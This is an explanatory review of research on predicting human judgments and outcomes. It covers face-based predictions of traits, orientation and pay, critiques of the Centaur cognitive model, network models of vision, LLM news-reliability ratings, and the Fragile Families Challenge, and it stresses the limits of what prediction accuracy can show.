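| Face recognition network | 128 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Object recognition network | 26 (condensed from 100,352) | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Facial measurements | 30 | 0.38 | Not tested |

For the last column, the researchers altered the 60 portraits by removing colour, removing hair or evening out the brightness. They then compared the models' predictions for the altered portraits with people's ratings of the originals, assuming that people would judge the altered versions similarly.

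The two networks accounted for almost the same variation in people's ratings of the original portraits, but altering the portraits showed that the networks relied on different cues. Much of the object recognition features' success came from shortcuts, because these features depended heavily on properties of the photograph, such as its lighting and the hair around the face.

The face recognition features held up much better, but Keles and colleagues found that a model fitted to one judgment could also predict people's ratings on others. The "feminine" model also predicted how aggressive, competent, beautiful and criminal people thought a face looked, although none of the 14 models had been fitted to ratings of criminality. In the set of 60 portraits, the "trustworthy" model predicted "feminine" and "criminal" ratings better than it predicted "trustworthy" ratings.

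This happens because people's judgments of faces are closely related to one another. Earlier research found that two to four underlying dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation in such ratings. The models reproduced these relationships. Keles and colleagues found no significant difference between how strongly two judgments correlated in the ratings and in the models' weights.

If ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" had a correlation of −0.7, a model that measured femininity perfectly, and nothing else, would predict "criminal" ratings with a correlation of 0.7 once its sign was reversed. If a researcher had fitted that model to "criminal" ratings and checked it only against those ratings, it would seem to have learned what people think a criminal looks like. It might then be called a "criminal" model, even though it measured only femininity.

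Some models predicted another judgment better than the one they were trained to predict, but differences in noise between the ratings could produce this result. If the "trustworthy" ratings in a test set were noisier than the "criminal" ratings, a model could have learned trustworthiness judgments exactly and still correlate more strongly with "criminal". However, cross-prediction appeared in all five collections, which noise in one set of ratings can't explain.

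Keles and colleagues also tried to find out which judgments were responsible for the cross-prediction. For each pair of models, they removed from one model's predictions everything the other could account for, then measured how much cross-prediction was left. Trustworthiness mattered most in two of the sets of studio portraits, attractiveness in the Facebook photographs, and masculinity or femininity in the computer-generated faces and the remaining set of portraits. So the same "competent" model might rely mainly on signs of trustworthiness in one set of photographs and on attractiveness in another. The researchers recommend checking related judgments before saying what a model has learned. Whether the model helps explain how people judge faces is a separate question.

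### From impressions to traits

If a model predicts impressions well, how much can it reveal about the people in the photographs? Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with impressions, impressions have a correlation of 0.1 with the actual trait, and the model holds no other information about the trait. Then

correlation with the trait = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The model's predictions have a correlation of 0.08 with the trait, which gives an R² of 0.0064, so they account for less than 1% of the variation in the trait. Millions more ratings would hardly help, because even a perfect model of impressions would have a correlation of only 0.1 with the trait.

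Without the condition that the model has no other information about the trait, the correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 are compatible with any correlation between the model's predictions and the trait from −0.52 to 0.68. There is no particular reason to expect a model fitted to impressions to pick up other information about the trait, but the only way to be sure is to test its predictions against independent measurements of the trait.

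The figure of 0.1 is made up, but it is realistic for some traits. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies that compared strangers' ratings of ordinary photographs with measures of personality. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.16 for conscientiousness and from −0.11 to 0.20 for agreeableness. Some studies found higher correlations for extraversion, where the range was 0.02 to 0.42. First impressions therefore sometimes provide evidence about a person, but it is usually weak.

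### Sexual orientation and criminality

Researchers can avoid the limits of impressions by using the trait itself as the label. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski collected photographs from online profiles, along with the sexual orientation people had stated, and used a face recognition network and a regression to predict orientation from the photographs. Given one gay and one straight person of the same sex, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, and human judges were less accurate.

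Identifying which of two people belongs to a minority is much easier than finding members of that minority in a crowd. If a classifier were right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, then in a group of 1,000 men that included 50 gay men, it would label about 40 gay men and 180 straight men as gay. More than four in five of the men it labeled gay would be straight.

The larger dispute is about why the model worked. Wang and Kosinski argued that gay men and lesbians tend to have "gender atypical" faces, and in an early version of their paper, they claimed strong support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Andrews and colleagues accept that the model found a real pattern in the photographs, but object that its accuracy can't show what caused the pattern. People choose their profile photographs, as well as their haircut, make-up, glasses and expression.

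Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell tested this alternative in 2018 by surveying 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight people differed on average in how often they wore make-up or glasses or had facial hair, and the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about these habits could predict orientation nearly as well as the face model.

In 2019, John Leuner repeated Wang and Kosinski's study with 20,910 photographs from dating sites. A similar network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women. Leuner then blurred the faces until little more than colour and brightness remained, and a model trained on these images was still right for 63% of men and 72% of women. Most of the information needed for these predictions was therefore available without any detail of the face's shape.

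Leuner's other results make the grooming explanation less certain. The models' predictions changed little when a person changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or the angle of their head. A model that used only facial proportions also did better than chance, at 62% for men and 72% for women, although expression and camera distance can alter proportions in a photograph. Leuner concluded that dating photographs contain much information about sexual orientation, but left open how much comes from the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

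A more recent experiment shows that high accuracy is possible even when there is no trait to detect. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) started with 1,002 computer-generated faces, which have no sexual orientation. They asked an older image model from Google and one from OpenAI to make each face "look" gay or straight without adding flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost always complied, while OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces.

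Datta and colleagues then trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. When the researchers split the "gay" images into two random sets, the classifiers did little better than chance at telling the sets apart. The image models had evidently applied a consistent stereotype. Yet when the researchers asked the same image models whether a person in a photograph was gay, the models consistently refused to answer, typically on the grounds that appearance can't reveal sexual orientation.

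This experiment shows that a classifier can reach similar accuracy using only differences in presentation, so accuracy alone is poor evidence for a biological cause. It doesn't show that Wang and Kosinski's model learned a stereotype, because their labels came from real people.

Studies of criminality have more basic problems. Andrews and colleagues discuss one by Wu and Zhang, whose best model used Chinese identity photographs to identify people who had been arrested, with 89.5% accuracy. Wu and Zhang described their method as free of human bias, although an arrest is only a proxy for crime.

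Another study sorted faces into "normal", "criminal", "drug addicted" and "autistic", also with an accuracy of 89.5%. The pictures came from the web, and Andrews and colleagues think the search terms were probably the category names. An image search for criminals mostly returns police mugshots, so the model may have learned to recognise mugshots. All the autistic people in the published examples appeared to have a chromosomal disorder, which most autistic people do not have, so the model may have learned to recognise those disorders instead.

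### Personality from photographs

Kachur and colleagues made a more careful attempt to predict personality. They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks and offered them a free personality report. The final dataset contained 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people who had answered a 75-item questionnaire about the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers asked for neutral expressions and no make-up. They removed photographs with strong expressions or turned heads, converted the rest to greyscale and cropped them around the face.

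One network converted each photograph into 128 numbers, and a second predicted the five traits from those numbers. On 1,245 people held back from training, the correlation between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from 0.14 for openness in women to 0.36 for conscientiousness in men, with an average of 0.24. At that average, the model would correctly guess which of two people scored higher on a trait about 58% of the time.

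Kachur and colleagues call these correlations modest and say that the method can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. They add that strangers who meet someone in person do no better on average, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.29. They suggest that a face might reflect personality because genes and hormones affect both, because people may develop the character that others expect from their looks, and because habitual expressions may change the face.

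The study can't rule out simpler explanations. The researchers acknowledge that light make-up, camera angle and other choices made in taking and sharing a photograph could have influenced the predictions. Age may also have contributed. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, and conscientiousness tends to rise with age, so a model that only estimated age would predict conscientiousness with some success.

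Another result suggests that the model used more than the shape of the face. Its predictions for different traits were often more strongly correlated than people's questionnaire answers were. Among women, for example, the correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism was −0.51 in the questionnaires but −0.77 in the predictions. Kachur and colleagues mention a possible biological reason, but they also say that differences in picture quality could shift several predictions at once.

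The other result comes from a 2017 study by Hu and colleagues, who used detailed 3D images taken under controlled conditions. Their correlations were 0.11 to 0.21 for men and between −0.06 and 0.11 for women. These are lower than Kachur and colleagues' figures for most traits. The difference may be because some of the information is in how people photograph themselves, but it may also be because Hu and colleagues had only about 400 people of each sex and used a different kind of model.

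### Photographs and pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, the economists Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) applied an updated version of this model to the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with an American MBA. They report that the model's "Photo Big 5" scores predict the rank of a person's business school, their pay and how often they change jobs. The figures here come from an earlier draft, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025).

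The study combined the five scores, separately for men and women, in the way that best predicted pay in the first job after graduation. It then compared the top fifth of people on this combined score with the bottom fifth.

| Difference in first pay after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom fifths, adjusted for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also adjusted for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.3% | 4.7% |
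| Also adjusted for occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| For comparison, White and Black graduates, without the adjustment for occupation | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Guenzel and colleagues also describe the effect of attractiveness as much smaller than the 4.3% for men, but the two figures are on different scales. The 4.3% is the difference between the top and bottom fifths of the combined personality scores, while the effect of attractiveness is 1.4% for each standard deviation. If the combined scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so 4.3% is about 1.5% per standard deviation. By that measure, the personality scores and attractiveness predict men's pay about equally well. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that both leave nearly all the variation in pay unexplained.

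The case for inferring personality from photos is that personality seems to matter for careers but is hard to measure in large groups. Few datasets contain both personality tests and job histories, and applicants can fake their test answers. The photo scores were only weakly related to grades and admission test scores, so they might give employers new information. Some of the findings also resembled those from research with real personality tests. For example, higher conscientiousness scores were associated with attending a better school, and higher extraversion scores with higher pay for men.

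The researchers nevertheless say nobody should take their study as support for using the technology in hiring. They describe it as statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change. An employer could adjust the scores to give equal results by race and sex, but would still reject some people in each group because of their faces. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that the technology could also discourage people from working on their character, since the improvement might not show on their face.

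Gizmodo's *We’re Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticised the study because none of the graduates had taken a personality test. Kachur and colleagues' results partly answer this criticism by showing that the original model's scores contain some information about personality. But the average correlation was 0.24, so self-reported personality accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those scores. The rest comes from other differences between photographs, any of which might be what predicts pay.

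Grooming and photo quality may explain some of the result. People from richer families may have better haircuts and photographers, as well as better connections. Guenzel and colleagues adjusted for blur, glasses, smiling, likely photo editing and an automated attractiveness score, which should remove some of this effect but not all. Pay could also affect the photograph. The men looked 34 on average in their photographs but had finished their MBA at about 30, so many of the pictures were probably taken after they started their first post-MBA job.

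For 273 people, the researchers also had a photograph from their business school's directory, taken on average eight years earlier. The scores from the two photographs agreed fairly well. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one flattering picture or on later success, but it doesn't rule out grooming or social background as explanations, because these can be as stable as personality.

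Employers' reactions to looks could produce the same result even if the photographs contained no information about personality. Suppose recruiters prefer candidates who look outgoing, whether or not they are. A model that detects an outgoing look would then accurately predict who gets the better jobs, because recruiters acted on that impression. Adjusting for attractiveness doesn't rule this out, since a person can look outgoing or reliable without being attractive. Guenzel and colleagues include other people's perceptions among the possible links between faces and personality, and leave it to others to work out which links matter.

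The pay data make the result harder to interpret. LinkedIn doesn't show salaries, so the data provider, Revelio Labs, estimated them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people who match on all of these get the same estimate, even if one negotiated a much higher salary. The photo scores therefore predict the kind of job a person gets, which is also what a recruiter's first impression could influence most.

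A better test would give the graduates a personality questionnaire and collect their actual salaries. If the photo scores still predicted pay among people with the same questionnaire results, something other than the traits the questionnaire measures would probably explain the link. Some employers see candidates' faces before choosing whom to interview and others don't, so comparing the two groups would help show whether the explanation is how recruiters react to faces.

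## Does a model that predicts human judgments explain them?

Accurately predicting pay from photographs does not show whether personality, grooming or recruiters' reactions explain the link between the two. Likewise, accurately predicting people's choices or judgments does not show how people make them, because a model can produce the same answers by a different process. This matters when someone uses the model in place of people, because its answers may differ from theirs on cases unlike those it predicted well.

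### Same answers, different processes

Suppose a teacher marks 100 essays by the quality of their arguments, and the better essays are also longer. One model assesses the arguments and another counts the words. If quality and length are correlated closely enough, both models will predict the marks equally well, and testing them on 1,000 more essays of the same kind won't distinguish them. Testing them on a long essay with a weak argument will distinguish them, because the teacher will give it a low mark and the word counter will predict a high one.

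If two processes give the same answers on every case in a test, the test can't show which of them people use. A good fit still counts against models that fit worse, and a model that can't predict people's judgments is unlikely to explain them. But ruling out the word counter doesn't prove that the teacher assesses arguments the way the other model does, because a third process might pass the same test. Two processes could even agree on every possible essay and still work differently inside. Telling them apart would take another kind of evidence, such as how long people need to answer.

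Researchers can change a cue for the people or for the model. For example, they can give the teacher a long, weak essay, or delete the arguments from the essays that the model reads. The second kind of test is more common because it is much cheaper to run, but it provides no direct evidence about how the teacher grades.

In 2016, Renqiao Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting people's judgments about whether a stack of blocks would fall. One approach simulated the physics roughly, as a video game does, and the other used neural networks that had learned from examples. Both predicted the judgments to a similar degree, but only the simulation carried over to new situations the way people did. That is a good reason to prefer the simulation to those networks, although a different network might also have carried over the way people did.

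### How Centaur learned to predict choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known attempt to predict human choices across many kinds of experiment with a single model. To build it, the researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, on topics including gambling, memory, learning and planning, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback, and called the collection Psych-101.

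The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained extra ones equal to 0.15% of that number. The loss covered only the participants' responses, so training rewarded the model for predicting their choices, not the wording of the instructions.

The researchers trained the model on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, the model read the session up to that point and gave a probability to every possible response. They scored it by the average negative log-likelihood:

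score = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

N is the number of choices and p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each 64% would score about 0.44.

The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One used a familiar task but changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets. Another had three options, while the closest training experiments had two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

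| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case, but some of these wins were easier than they look. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everyone, while psychologists normally fit the parameters to each individual. In the three-option test, giving each option equal probability would have scored 1.10, only slightly worse than the specialised model. The logic questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, giving each answer equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

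Later work with smaller models also found that predicting new experiments is much harder than predicting new people. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. All 14 did better than the best model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new experiments.

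### Taking the task away

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what the task requires of people, its predictions should suffer badly when the description of the task disappears. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. They altered the text in three ways:

| What Centaur read | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
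|---|---|
| The record of the session, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the person's previous choices | 2 of 4 |

In each of the first two conditions, Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it was using some of what they removed.

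The results show that Centaur can beat the specialised models without the instructions, so beating them is poor evidence that it follows the task as people do. The results are weaker evidence that it ignores the task, because the rest of the record can reveal the rules. In one experiment, people decided whether to plant trees in two gardens, and a careful reader could work out most of the rules from the descriptions of each tree, the person's choice and the points that followed.

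The false instruction is also a doubtful test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and if the record shows someone pressing both keys, that person plainly wasn't following an order always to press J, so a good predictor should ignore the order. The third condition is a better test because it removes the task altogether, and Centaur still made the best predictions in two experiments. In those experiments, people's earlier choices must strongly predict their next ones, perhaps because people tend to repeat themselves or alternate.

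Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar view in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even when they gave it no task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models when they removed the choice history. They suspect that Centaur learned a shortcut, which here would be predicting from the pattern of past choices alone.

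Oh and Gobet tested that suspicion on their smaller models, using around 30 experiments. They kept each session's layout and the person's choices, but replaced the details of what the person saw and the feedback with generic placeholders. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned, by their measure, and left the predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the trials made little difference when they were independent, but did matter when each one depended on earlier answers. Choice history alone can't account for how these models work. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of Centaur, which is much larger, and strange text full of placeholders could harm a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing details.

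### What a removal test can't show

If a model predicts people well without some piece of information, it doesn't necessarily follow that people didn't need it either. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, tested this inference on artificial participants whose decision rule was known exactly. The participants chose repeatedly among four options with changing rewards. In one version, they made 10% of their choices at random and based the rest entirely on past rewards.

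A language model trained on records that included the rewards typically gave the actual choice a probability of 68%. When Xie trained it on records without rewards, the figure was still 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewards determined nearly every choice, although the small difference between the two results might suggest that they hardly mattered. The model could still predict choices without reward data because past choices carry much of the same information. Someone who keeps picking one option has probably been getting good rewards from it.

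Xie then took the model trained with rewards and replaced its input rewards with a different participant's, leaving the choices unchanged. The probability it typically gave the actual choice fell from 68% to 56%. Under the true decision rule, that probability fell from 70% to 9% with the same swap. So the model predicted almost as well as the true rule on ordinary records, but its predictions changed far too little when the rewards changed.

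Removal tests on Centaur therefore can't show that people ignore instructions or rewards. They also give a reason to distrust Centaur where psychologists would most like to use it, such as in estimating how people would respond to an untested change to an experiment.

### Letting the model choose for itself

Testing a model by having it predict one choice at a time can hide serious faults. For example, one of two options in a game might pay out more often until halfway through, when they swap. A model that always expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, because people switch only occasionally and the model is given their actual choice before each new prediction. If the model plays the game itself, it keeps repeating its own first choice, even after the options swap.

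Binz and colleagues recognised this problem and let Centaur play several games using its own choices. In one, players choose between two slot machines, either exploring or staying with what they know. Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, and both explored to a similar degree.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results. In a game like the one with the swap, Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices, which came from a simple learning model rather than people. But it adapted less when it played the game itself, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

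Namazova and colleagues also used the slot-machine task and found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they had more turns left. This appears to contradict the original result, but Binz and colleagues measured average earnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine at each stage. These measures can give different results because a player can earn a typical total while making atypical choices along the way.

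### Is Centaur a theory of anything?

Some psychologists would remain unimpressed even if Centaur passed all these tests. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that the original tests were not severe enough, and that Centaur behaves wildly implausibly under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks basic human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that critics pointed to its superhuman reaction times and its recall of far more digits than people can remember. Bowers and colleagues also argue that even a perfect imitation might teach psychologists nothing, because successful prediction does not imply successful explanation.

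Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory should rule some results out. Every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering things better as more time passes, or remembering long lists better than short ones. Either finding would count against those theories but not against Centaur, which could be trained on the strange results and would probably learn them. They therefore call Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They also observe that nobody had given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. Participants in the original experiments might see pictures or respond under time pressure, so they and Centaur were not always doing the same task.

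*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that different systems can fit the same choices. The researchers gave other language models a description of one planning task from the original study, without training them on human choices. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. They also matched brain recordings closely, which weakens another claim about Centaur. Binz and colleagues had reported that brain activity became easier to predict from Centaur's internal numbers after it was trained on human choices.

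Binz and colleagues were more careful in the original paper than some critics suggest. They describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and they give an example of how a purely predictive model could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. This rule predicted choices better than the three rules in the experiment's original study, but not as well as Centaur.

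The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A new rule that blended the two considerations predicted choices as well as Centaur did. The blended rule is a possible explanation because it specifies what people consider and how they combine it. Centaur's predictions showed that the earlier rule had missed something predictable. However, the researchers adjusted the rule after seeing these people's choices, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

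### A smaller model from the same researchers

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. The closest thing to an answer is probably CORE, a new model from two of them. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) write that fitting human choices is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition. They don't respond to the critics directly, but CORE addresses some of the same complaints.

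Binz and Schulz built CORE, a model with 452,608 parameters, from established ideas in psychology. Each of its six memory layers stores associations, lets them fade, and records only what it failed to predict. The researchers fitted CORE to choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes the full dataset, which covers 208,021 participants.

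CORE predicted held-back choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Overall, its score corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 52% for Centaur. The comparison may favor CORE, because it had trained on other people in the same experiments, while Centaur's original training data came from the smaller collection. Binz and Schulz also ran CORE as an artificial participant, and it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they checked from the original studies. It did worst on language and social judgment, probably because people use knowledge in those tasks that CORE never had.

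CORE's design lets researchers remove one psychological principle at a time. With forgetting removed, for example, CORE predicted choices less well and reproduced only 42 effects. This result is more informative than knowing that some part of a 70-billion-parameter model matters. But it shows what CORE's predictions depend on, not what people do, and Xie found the same limit when removing rewards.

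One part of CORE shows how easily a model can get better at predicting human judgments without explaining them. It converts text into speech sounds before processing it, which improved CORE's predictions compared with the usual method of splitting text into fragments. That might be because people process language as sounds. But the usual method needed about 1.75 million parameters to represent the fragments, while CORE needed 11,136 for the sounds. The larger version fitted its training data better and new data worse, a common result of having too many parameters. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that parts of CORE have no theoretical basis yet and that its computations are not interpretable, even if its principles are.

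### Networks as models of vision

Psychologists had already had much of this argument about vision. Networks trained to recognise objects predicted people's mistakes and brain activity better than other models did. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that this evidence came from image sets that did not vary one feature at a time, so the networks might succeed by using different features from people. They found that networks accounted for almost none of the results of experiments designed to isolate particular features.

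In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always saw a cat, while the standard networks of the time tended to label the picture "elephant". Cats in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the fur of cats, so a network that relies on fur can match people's labels almost every time.

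Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Geirhos replied to Bowers and colleagues that networks improve quickly and often later succeed at tasks they now fail. They also argued that a good model should both predict and explain, and that researchers should not pursue one at the expense of the other. Their first point soon gained support when, in 2023, a very large network from Google went by shape in 87% of such pictures, compared with 96% for people. That result narrows one difference between networks and people, but doesn't explain why people rely on shape.

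Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, answered that explanation should come first. In practice, the disagreement is largely about how to choose between models. If the network that predicts best is usually the one most like human vision, comparing predictions is a sensible way to make progress, even before anyone understands how that network works. If it often isn't, researchers could spend years improving the wrong model.

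Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the best-fitting network is the right one when the right one is known. They adjusted each of 20 networks to fit 4.5 million human answers from a task in which people choose the odd one out of three photographs. The adjustment reweighted and mixed the numbers each network produces for an image. Models of face impressions use a similar fitted step.

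The researchers then used one adjusted network at a time to generate artificial answers in place of the human ones, with as much inconsistency as people show. They fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch and checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted them best. With 4.2 million trials, it did so less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a large experiment by ordinary standards, it did so less than half the time.

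Both figures are far above the 5% expected from guessing, so how well a network fits the data does help identify which network produced it. But the errors followed a pattern, with one network repeatedly fitting best when others had produced the data. Allowing less adjustment made the true source easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting real people's judgments. A researcher who looked only at predictions would therefore choose the method that is worst at telling models apart.

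Real studies are harder in one way because none of the candidate models is a human brain. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, which is equivalent to finding the long essay with the weak argument.

### Rating the news

People and organisations increasingly use language models' judgments, for example about whether a source can be trusted. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites by set criteria. The models labelled 2,286 sites reliable or unreliable from the text of their home pages, without being given a definition of reliability.

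The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They were less consistent on the sites it rated reliable, of which GPT-4o mini classified 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Among these reliable sites, the models classified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues think this reflects associations in the training data, where extreme rhetoric and false information often occur together, rather than a partisan preference. Their measure treats NewsGuard's ratings as correct, so any political skew in the ratings would show up as a skew in the models' errors.

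To investigate how the models reached their answers, Loru and colleagues asked them for keywords along with each rating. The models gave words about neutrality and transparency, or "local news", for reliable sites, and words such as "conspiracy" and the names of politicians for unreliable ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about evidence.

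The keywords don't establish that, because they are part of the model's answer, not a record of how it got there. A model that had already produced the rating "unreliable", for whatever reason, would probably add "misinformation" as a keyword, and a human expert who had checked every fact might choose the same word. Keywords that the models took from the home page are somewhat better evidence, since they point to something in the text. But nobody changed those words to see whether the rating changed.

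In a more revealing test, the researchers gave two models only the web address of each site. They scored the ratings with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore achieve most of their earlier agreement without reading the site, presumably because they had picked up its reputation in training. This is evidence against the idea that they assess the content carefully, but also against the idea that the page's wording determines their ratings. As with the rewards in Xie's experiment, the test shows that the models can do without the page, but leaves open how they use it when they have it.

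Loru and colleagues also asked 50 people without special expertise to rate Italian news sites, and had a newer Gemini model follow the same procedure. The people and Gemini each chose and ranked criteria, then read the home page and up to two articles. There were 27 sites that both could rate. The people's ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, while Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones. Of the sites that people trusted, it rated 77% unreliable.

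People and Gemini nearly always ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. Loru and colleagues say this probably reflects careful reasoning about content in people, and patterns of words learned in training in the model. They may be right, but the ranking can't show this because people and the model both put accuracy first. The people's poor agreement with NewsGuard gives no particular reason to think they were checking facts. Among the other criteria, Gemini gave more weight to whether a site discloses its owner, and people gave more weight to the tone and quality of the writing. These are differences in what they say matters, which may not be what determines their ratings.

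All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so its error rates may not apply to current ones. The problem with the keywords would apply equally to newer models. A better experiment would present the same articles under the names of different sites, and vary the facts and tone of an article separately. If people's ratings changed with the facts and the model's changed with the site name or the tone, that would be good evidence that they judge differently, however often they agreed on ordinary news sites.

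## Why are people's lives hard to predict even from rich data?

Centaur predicts what someone will choose next in an experiment, usually from a record of what that person has just done. Schools, banks and courts want to predict what will happen to someone years later, which is much harder, partly because their records are incomplete. Some American credit scores, for example, are based on files with little credit history. But predictions can be poor even when the records are detailed.

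### Two parts of a prediction error

Statisticians split a model's average squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

Y is the outcome, X is everything the data record about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. Among people with identical records, the model's average squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the irreducible error, Var(Y | X), which measures how much these people's outcomes vary around their average, E[Y | X]. The second is the squared difference between f(X) and that average, which Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) call learning error in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

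Suppose two children have identical records, but one ends up with a grade average of 2 and the other with 4. A model has to predict the same grade average for both. The best prediction is 3, which is off by 1 for each child, so the average squared error is 1. No model can do better with these records, so this error is called irreducible. A model that predicts 2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The extra 0.25, which equals (2.5 − 3)², is learning error.

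Irreducible error also puts a ceiling on R²:

highest possible R² = 1 − irreducible error / variance of Y

If irreducible error makes up 70% of the variance, no model can get an R² above 0.3, however many examples it learns from. But the error is irreducible only for a fixed set of records. A new question that told the two children apart would reduce it. "More data" can therefore mean different things:

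| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | Stays the same | Falls |
| More people, same information about each | Stays the same | Falls |
| More or better information, same people | Falls if the information is relevant | May rise |
| More people and more information | Falls if the information is relevant | May rise or fall |

Learning error may rise with more information because there are more combinations of answers to learn about and fewer examples of each.

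### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict life outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and given the children tests. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

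The organisers chose six outcomes from the next round of the study, when the children were 15. They gave participants the outcomes for half of the families and held back the rest for testing. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Child's grade average | 0.19 |
| Family's material hardship | About 0.2 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | About 0.05 |
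| Eviction | About 0.05 |
| Main caregiver laid off | About 0.05 |
| Main caregiver in job training | About 0.05 |

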